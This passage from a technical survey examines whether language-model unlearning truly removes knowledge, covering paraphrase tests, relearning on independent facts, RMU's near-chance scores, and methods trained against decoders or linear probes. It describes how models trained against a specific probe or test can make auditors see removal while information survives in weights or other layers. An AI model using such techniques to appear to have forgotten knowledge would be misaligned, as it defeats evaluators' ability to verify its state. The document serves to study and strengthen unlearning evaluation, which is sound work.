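A chance-level score also depends on how the tester phrased the questions. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, studied this with nine models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on invented facts, some to be forgotten and some to be retained, and made a matched reference model by repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten. They then used several methods to produce 820 unlearned models. In their paper, a "probe" is a phrasing used to test a fact, not a classifier on hidden states.

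The first test compared the unlearned models with the reference on phrasings from training, as is common practice. Models that looked adequate by this measure still retained facts when tested with new paraphrases. The average negative log-likelihood of the supposedly forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than that of facts a model had never learned (interval 2.48 to 3.16), which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high.

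NPO and gradient ascent mostly suppressed the phrasings used in unlearning. Of the models made with these and a similar method, 77 to 87 per cent failed the test on new paraphrases. Methods that edited the weights more directly, such as subtracting a set of weight differences, worked better on new phrasings but damaged facts the models were meant to keep.

Of the 322 models that passed on new paraphrases, only 28 per cent were statistically equivalent to the never-learned reference within 0.93 nats, a tolerance based on how much independently retrained references differed from one another. The researchers also made models that subtracted 10 from the logits of the forgotten answers. In 12 of 45 cases, such a model passed every test that did not involve further training. A linear probe would probably still detect the knowledge, because the subtraction does not change the hidden states.

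These were small models with a few invented facts, so the figures may not apply to knowledge from a large model's original training. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. It measured what share of its original accuracy each model lost on direct questions and on six kinds of question that required an extra reasoning step. For example, a model might have to name the continent a person's country is in, rather than the person's nationality.

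After unlearning with PALU, a Qwen3-14B model lost 80.4 per cent of its accuracy on direct questions but did slightly better than before on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. After unlearning with RMU, Llama-3.1-8B lost 22 per cent of its accuracy on direct questions and 88 per cent on questions that combined two conditions. A pass on one type of question is therefore weak evidence about the others. But these figures mix several effects, since a model can sometimes infer an answer from retained facts, and a fall in accuracy on multi-step questions may come from weaker reasoning.

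### Why hidden states are not the weights

Using more prompts and better probes would still test only the model's hidden states and outputs. The model's weights can hold information that doesn't appear in any hidden state the tester collects.

Suppose one layer adds g·c to the hidden state, where c is a vector that represents the cello and g is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly earlier layers detect Oda Brenwick's name. The weights determine both c and the rule for computing g. If unlearning pushes g to 0 for every question the tester asks about her, the layer adds nothing about the cello. If the fact doesn't enter the hidden state anywhere else, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can find it there. But c has not changed, so a different prompt or a little fine-tuning could raise g and add the cello to the hidden state again.

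Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition of removal that applies to the weights. Imagine that the biography had said Brenwick played the harp. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of the model that read about a cello. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights after the original training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data. Checking it directly would mean repeating the training with different versions of each fact, so Deeb and Roger use a relearning test instead.

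### Fine-tuning on independent facts

A relearning test is hard to interpret if the fine-tuning data contain the answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on part of the forget set for 75 steps and then tested them on the forget set. For a model unlearned with gradient difference on the MUSE news articles, this raised its score on continuing the passages from 22.5 to 73.2. The original model scored only 56.3, so the fine-tuning must have taught the unlearned model some of the text again.

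Deeb and Roger avoid this by choosing facts that a model can't guess from one another. They unlearn all of the facts, fine-tune the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. In the novelist example, a tester would fine-tune the model on the instruments of 400 forgotten novelists and then ask about the other 100, including Brenwick. The model can't work out Brenwick's instrument from the 400 answers, so if it now picks the cello far more often than chance, the knowledge must already have been in its weights.

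The researchers mainly used Llama-3 8B and tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. They presented each fact as plain text for unlearning, then used multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning and testing. Three of the datasets covered knowledge from the model's original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap. They ran each test on two different splits of the data, with 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for scoring.

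The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. On all three datasets, every unlearning method had a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent when it had reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 per cent.

The recovery rate slightly overstates what remained, because both accuracies include correct guesses. If the original model scores 80 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means an accuracy of 70.4 per cent. Subtracting the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options gives (70.4 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 83 per cent of the original advantage over chance. A model that had lost all of the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about 31 per cent (25/80).

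The fourth dataset paired random names with random years of birth. Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model these facts by fine-tuning. After unlearning with gradient difference or wrong-answer training, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. As a control, they gave a model that had never learned the birthdays the same fine-tuning as the unlearned models, and its best accuracy was 31.2 per cent. If the original model's accuracy was close to 100 per cent, a recovery rate under 35 per cent is about what complete removal would produce. RMU's recovery rate stayed high on this dataset too.

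Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a shallow way that is easy to reverse. They used only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as TOFU, whose facts all come from fine-tuning. A method that removes these facts may only hide facts that a model learned in its original training.

They also ran a positive control. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the upper half, so the facts had to remain in the lower half. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35 per cent, and fine-tuning on independent birthdays brought it back to 83 per cent. The test can therefore recover facts known to remain in the weights. A failed recovery still does not prove that the facts were removed, because unlearning could have hidden each one in a separate part of the model, in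 which case exposing some would not expose the others.

Deeb and Roger used lettered multiple-choice questions for both fine-tuning and testing, so their recovery rates may not carry over to written answers. In Feng and colleagues' 2025 tests, brief fine-tuning tended to restore accuracy only on lettered questions. Some of the recovery on WMDP could also come from a restored tendency to choose detailed options. That tendency is unlikely to explain the recovery on dates of historical events, where every option is a year.

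### Two readings of RMU's low scores

Models unlearned with RMU often score near chance on both tests, and researchers disagree about why. RMU may have erased the knowledge, or it may have disrupted the models' retrieval of it so that neither test can detect it. The table compares what each explanation predicts.

| Test | If RMU erased the knowledge | If RMU disrupted retrieval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
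| Letter logits and linear probes | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance for most models |
| Reworded questions | No recovery | Recovery if the new wording restores retrieval | Little recovery in Zephyr-7B |
| Generative decoder | Same as a never-trained reference | Possibly higher | More leakage than other methods, but no reference |
| Fine-tuning on independent facts | No recovery | Large recovery | At least 88 per cent recovery for knowledge from original training |

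Both explanations predict the first result, so more tests of that kind would not show which one is correct. Both also predict Dingeto's near-baseline recognition scores after RMU.

The fine-tuning result favours the explanation that unlearning disrupted retrieval. Deeb and Roger also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released. In another experiment with Llama-3, they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was meant to retain fell to 25 per cent. Even then, fine-tuning on some historical dates restored much of the model's accuracy on others.

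Zhang, Qian and colleagues offer a possible mechanism in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025). They removed one word of the prompt at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell, to find which words the answer depended on. These words usually changed after unlearning when the model got a question wrong, and changed less when it still got the question right. This held for all six methods, including RMU. They also recovered some of the missing answers by changing only the prompt.

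This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning result. The researchers measured which words influenced whatever answer the model now gave, and a wrong answer would probably depend on different words in any case. The prompt changes also recovered little from RMU models on news articles and the Harry Potter books, so if RMU only disrupts retrieval, rewording the prompt seldom restores it.

The models that Deeb and Roger tested therefore retained most of the knowledge after unlearning. This finding is consistent with the earlier probe results, because RMU may have removed the answer from the hidden states that the probes read while leaving in the weights what the model needed to produce it again.

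### The bound that a chance result does establish

A chance result limits what a particular kind of reader can extract from particular inputs. Ravfogel and colleagues express this with V-information, where V is a chosen family of classifiers:

V-information = H(Y) − lowest cross-entropy of any classifier in V

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone reads the hidden state. In the string-instrument example, the same hidden states give a V-information of 0 bits for linear classifiers and 1 bit for a family that includes the product r₁r₂.

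Suppose a linear truth probe reaches a cross-entropy of 0.68 nats on equally common right and wrong answers. A constant guess of 50% would get 0.693, so the probe extracts about 0.02 bits per text. This is an approximate upper limit for other linear probes only if training came close to finding the best one, and the example with 4,096 entries shows that training can fail to do so. The limit also applies only to the layer and token position tested, and to texts like those in the test.

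Forced-choice results need the same qualifications. The earlier limit of about 3 per cent, for a model that scores 25 per cent on WMDP biology, applies only to its ability to pick the right letter on those questions in that wording. Testing more wordings and readers widens the scope, but a claim about the weights would still require further training on independent facts. If that training failed to recover the knowledge, the result would apply only to the fine-tuning tried.

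## Unlearning methods trained to pass these tests

A chance-level score is even weaker evidence when the developer used the test to train the model. Most of the unlearning methods discussed so far do not do this, but some newer ones do. DF-MCQ trains the model to spread its probability evenly across the answers to multiple-choice questions, PARS trains it against a decoder that reads its hidden states, and probe-geometry alignment trains it against a linear probe.

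### Why training on a test weakens it

A pass is strong evidence that a model has lost the knowledge only if models that have lost it pass much more often than models that still have it. If the pass rates are 90 per cent for models that have lost it and 10 per cent for models that still have it, a pass should raise a tester's probability of removal from 50 to 90 per cent. But if developers train their models to pass, and 80 per cent of those that keep the knowledge learn to do so, a pass should raise it only from 50 to 53 per cent.

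*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes this problem in benchmarks that count wrong or missing answers as forgetting. Methods that block answers have an advantage because they optimize what these benchmarks count, so "better unlearning" often means more reliable suppression of answers.

The same thing can happen with classifiers on hidden states. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which their dataset inferred from dialect and location. They simultaneously trained a second classifier, the adversary, to predict race from the network's hidden state, and trained the network to make the adversary fail. The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0 per cent, against 50 for guessing. But when they froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same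 design on the same data, it reached 56.0 per cent.

A classifier had reached 64.5 per cent when the network was trained without the adversary. The method therefore removed more than half of the advantage over guessing, though the adversary's score suggested that it had removed all of it. The network had adapted to one adversary, and a new one could still find the remaining information. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) therefore recommends freezing the network and training the adversary further before concluding that information is gone.

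### Flattening the choice between options

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, distinguish removing a fact from hiding it among false ones. They say a model has unlearned a fact if it is as uncertain about the answer as a model trained without that fact. Obfuscation adds wrong answers but leaves the right one in place, so the model remains less uncertain than it should be. They accept that the two have no clear boundary.

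Their method, DF-MCQ, has a language model write passages about the person to be forgotten and turn them into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. It doesn't need to know the right answers. For each question, it measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's probabilities for the option letters and a flat distribution. If P(c) is the probability of letter c and there are C options, the loss is

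Σ P(c) log(P(c)/(1/C)) = log C − H(P)

where H(P) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's choice. Minimizing the loss therefore maximizes the entropy. A second term keeps the letter probabilities close to the original model's on questions about other people.

If the loss reaches zero, the model gives every letter the same probability on the training questions, but its hidden states may still encode the answer. For example, a rule in the last few layers could detect Oda Brenwick's name next to lettered options and equalize the letters' probabilities, while a probe on an earlier layer could still identify the cello.

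The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with real people from Wikipedia. They compared it with WHP+, an obfuscation method that trains the model on passages about other people under the target's name. The last column covers questions about other matters in the same Wikipedia articles, knowledge the model was meant to keep.

| Model | Written questions refused | Five-option accuracy | Entropy of the choice | Five-option accuracy on material to keep |
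|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 74.3% | 0.18 | 76.7% |
| WHP+ | 9.2% | 36.7% | 1.10 | 73.1% |
| DF-MCQ | 92.7% | 18.9% | 1.61 | 63.2% |

With five options, chance is 20 per cent and the highest possible entropy is log 5, or 1.61. DF-MCQ reaches both, but its loss directly trains the model towards them. The test questions were new, but they had the same format as the training questions and concerned the same people.

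Entropy is also a poor measure of whether the model can still rank the options. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.22 and each wrong one 0.195 would choose correctly every time, but its entropy would still round to 1.61. The accuracy here rules this out for lettered questions.

The losses in the last column suggest that part of the effect comes from the question format. Accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell by 13.5 points on questions with lettered options, but the model's score on questions that required written answers did not fall. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) also finds that methods with the same multiple-choice score can differ significantly in their written answers.

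The refusals are more informative, because the model began to say that it had no information even though the loss uses only letters. But Sun and colleagues also tuned the training to produce these refusals. After each round, they asked the model for a passage about the person, and they adjusted the learning rate until it refused. A model can also refuse while still having the knowledge, as the earlier tests on hazardous biology showed.

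Forced yes-or-no questions come closer to an independent test. The DF-MCQ model answered yes to 78 per cent of true statements about the forgotten people, but to only 58 and 66 per cent of the false statements in two sets, which suggests that it still favoured the true ones. Most of that difference disappeared with two other sets of false statements, one of them built from the wrong options in its training questions, where the figures were 75 and 69 per cent. There were only 23 true statements, too few for a firm conclusion. The researchers did not probe the hidden states or try to restore the missing facts by retraining.

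A flat distribution is not quite the right target under their own definition. A model that was never trained on text about Benedetto Varchi, one of the people in the test, might still favor Italy as his birthplace because of his name. DF-MCQ trains away that preference too. It avoids the inverted preference that can result from repeatedly lowering the right answer's probability, but it can leave the model spreading probability more evenly across the answers than a model that never had the knowledge.

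### Training against a decoder

After Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered answers from unlearned models with generative decoders, they built the same kind of decoder into an unlearning method, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS). For a forget-set text x, a decoder φ on layer ℓ has the loss

D(ℓ) = −average of log P_φ(xₜ | R_ℓ(x before t))

where R_ℓ is the hidden state at that layer. A low loss means that the decoder can predict the text well. The model's own training minimizes

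L_forget + α L_retain − β × average of D(ℓ) over the chosen layers

with the best available decoder at each layer. L_forget is the NPO loss, L_retain is ordinary training on the retain set, and α and β are adjustable weights. The minus sign rewards the model for making the decoders fail. For the MUSE news articles, the researchers used layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of Llama-2 7B.

If every decoder were the best possible, a high loss would limit what any decoder of this type could read from those four layers on those texts. It would not limit nonlinear decoders or decoders at other layers. Decoder training only approximates the best decoder, and a decoder that lags behind the model can be confidently wrong. The best decoder's average loss can't exceed log 32,000, or 10.4 nats, because a decoder with zero weights gives each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens the same probability. An outdated decoder's loss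 can exceed that, so unlearning can make the decoder fail by rearranging the information without removing any.

The table shows the results on MUSE news before and after the 75-step relearning test described earlier. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, and SURE is designed so that unlearning still holds when the weights are stored at lower precision. Lower is better, except in the last column.

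| Method | Verbatim, before | Knowledge, before | Verbatim, after | Knowledge, after | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 41.5 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 38.7 | 39.5 | 49.5 | 40.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

Before relearning, PARS is no better than the other methods. Its knowledge score of 40.1 is in the middle of their range, and well above the 33.1 that Lee and colleagues measured for a never-trained reference in their own experiments. After relearning, its verbatim score is 26.8, compared with 41.3 for SAM. The PARS researchers emphasize this comparison and report reductions of 61 per cent in the verbatim score and 19 per cent in the knowledge score, but the figures in their table give 35 and 10 per cent. SURE is also slightly better than SAM after relearning.

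This is still the best evidence that training against a decoder can do more than defeat that decoder. The training objective did not include relearning, and PARS kept about as much of the retain set as the other methods. It also leaked slightly less than they did under repeated sampling and adversarial prompts.

The evidence is weaker on TOFU. PARS had the lowest leakage score in the written answers, 13.0 compared with 18.6 for NPO, but after relearning both scored 20.4. The researchers claim perfect forgetting on this benchmark, but a score of 13.0 does not support that claim.

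Slower relearning does not necessarily mean that less knowledge remains. The fine-tuning data came from the forget set, so the scores mix recovered knowledge with new learning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that relearning easily reverses changes along the dominant components of hidden states but largely preserves changes along minor components. A method could therefore resist relearning because its changes are hard to reverse, even if some of the information remains in the model.

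Another result suggests that PARS makes forget-set text too improbable in some models. The researchers used a membership test that takes the least likely 40 per cent of tokens in a forget-set text and measures how many standard deviations their log-probabilities lie from the average over the vocabulary. On TOFU, the original model scored −1.8 and the other unlearning methods between −3.1 and −6.3, but PARS scored −104.6. The researchers count lower scores as better, but by the standard in MUSE, an abnormally high loss also reveals that a text was in the training data. A model that had never seen the forget set is unlikely to score near −104.6.

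### Training against a linear probe

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* targets what the researchers call a memorization signature, a pattern in the hidden states that distinguishes texts the model has memorized from similar texts it has not. They pair each memorized text with a paraphrase. For example, the MIT software licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its partner begins "Permission is explicitly denied". They train a logistic probe on all pairs but one and test it on the pair they left out. To allow for ordinary differences between texts, they subtract the accuracy of a probe that separates two paraphrases, neither of which the model has memorized:

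signature = accuracy(memorized against paraphrase) − accuracy(paraphrase against paraphrase)

Averaged over layers, the signature was 0.35 for Pythia-70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral-7B. Not all of the signature comes from memorization. On a slightly smaller set of texts, Pythia-70M scored 0.32, and a copy with random weights, which cannot have memorized anything, scored 0.19. The difference between the two was much clearer in later layers, where the random copy's signature disappeared.

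The method adds a penalty to ordinary training:

λ × average of (w·(h_memorized − h_paraphrase))²

Here w is the probe's direction at a given layer, h is the hidden state at the last token, and the average runs over layers and pairs. The researchers refit the probe every 25 steps on Pythia-70M. The penalty constrains only one number per layer for each pair, so the rest of the hidden state can stay unchanged. If the penalty reaches zero, the memorized texts and their paraphrases have the same average along w. This is the equal-means condition from LEACE for a single direction, and it does not restrict a probe that uses a different direction.

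Training Pythia-70M against the probe lowered the average log-probability of memorized tokens by 3.25 nats, which cut their typical probability to about 4 per cent of its original value. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 13 per cent on other text. Training the model to refuse lowered the log-probability by only 1.05 nats and raised perplexity by 26 per cent. Projecting out the probe's direction had hardly affected recitation, so training against the probe must have changed more than the direction the probe used.

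A new probe on the aligned model's last layer then got every held-out text wrong, a raw accuracy of zero. Such a probe still separates the texts perfectly, because reversing its answers makes them all correct. The researchers therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, which is 1.000 here. An auditor who only checked that the raw accuracy was no better than chance would report successful removal. With so few texts, however, the corrected score is often high by luck. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the best score across five layers was 0.929 or higher about one time in twenty.

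The researchers conclude that alignment reversed the signature without removing it. But leaving out one pair at a time could also produce a score of zero. Let dᵢ be the difference between the hidden states of pair i, and suppose alignment made the seven differences add up to zero. If the tester leaves out pair 1, the other six add up to −d₁. A probe that uses their average as its weights will then get pair 1 wrong, and the same happens when any other pair is left out. Reversing the probe's answers would work on these seven pairs, because their differences cancel out, but not necessarily on a memorized text from outside the set. Testing the reversed probe on such texts would show which explanation is right.

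Other probes provide better evidence that information survived. Because the method constrained only the last token, the researchers trained new logistic probes on hidden states averaged over all tokens. Their corrected accuracy was 0.914 to 0.955 in the middle layers. On Mistral-7B, corrected accuracy fell from at least 0.988 to between 0.500 and 0.714 at the five layers the method targeted, but was still 0.881 at a layer it did not target.

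The researchers then extended the penalty to the averaged hidden states of Pythia-70M. Scores for new logistic probes on these averages fell to between 0.548 and 0.568 in the middle layers, and recitation fell further. The best nonlinear classifier still reached 0.789, and the score at the last layer returned to 0.929. Training against one linear probe therefore weakened some nonlinear classifiers as well, but others still worked.

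### Tests withheld from training

To tell whether unlearning removed information or only rearranged it, a tester needs a test that wasn't used in training. A new probe should differ in kind from the developer's, for instance by being nonlinear, averaging over tokens or reading other layers. If the new probe succeeds where the original failed, and does better than it does on a never-trained reference model, the information is still there in another form.

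Even a model trained to imitate one that never learned the data needs a test outside its training target. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* taught nine secrets to a very small language model, then trained it to copy the output probabilities of a similar model that had never memorized them. It stopped producing the secrets and predicted other text almost as well as before. But a linear probe on its hidden states, which the training did not target, still scored 0.922, compared with at most 0.661 for the model it had copied.

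The tester should also withhold some wordings and related texts from the developer. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) compared scores on the data used for unlearning with scores on a surrogate set. Across three models, three datasets and two unlearning methods, none of its seven measures of forgetting gave consistent results on the two sets. If a developer used questions with lettered answers to train a model to forget that Brenwick plays the cello, the tester could ask for a written answer, or ask which section of an orchestra she would sit in.

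Relearning on forget-set data also needs a reference for comparison. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports a good result. Its models store knowledge of the Harry Potter books in a component that developers can switch off. With that component off, a model relearned the books at about the same rate as a model retrained without them. Neither Reisizadeh and colleagues nor the other two groups report such a comparison for their methods.

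Withholding a test also means not using its results to adjust the method. Once the developers of probe-geometry alignment have seen an averaging probe succeed and added it to the penalty, that probe's next score is no longer independent evidence, as they acknowledge. The same problem arises with the learning rate that Sun and colleagues tuned for refusals, even though the loss did not include refusals.

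Fine-tuning on independent facts would also be a withheld test, but none of the three papers reports it for its own method.
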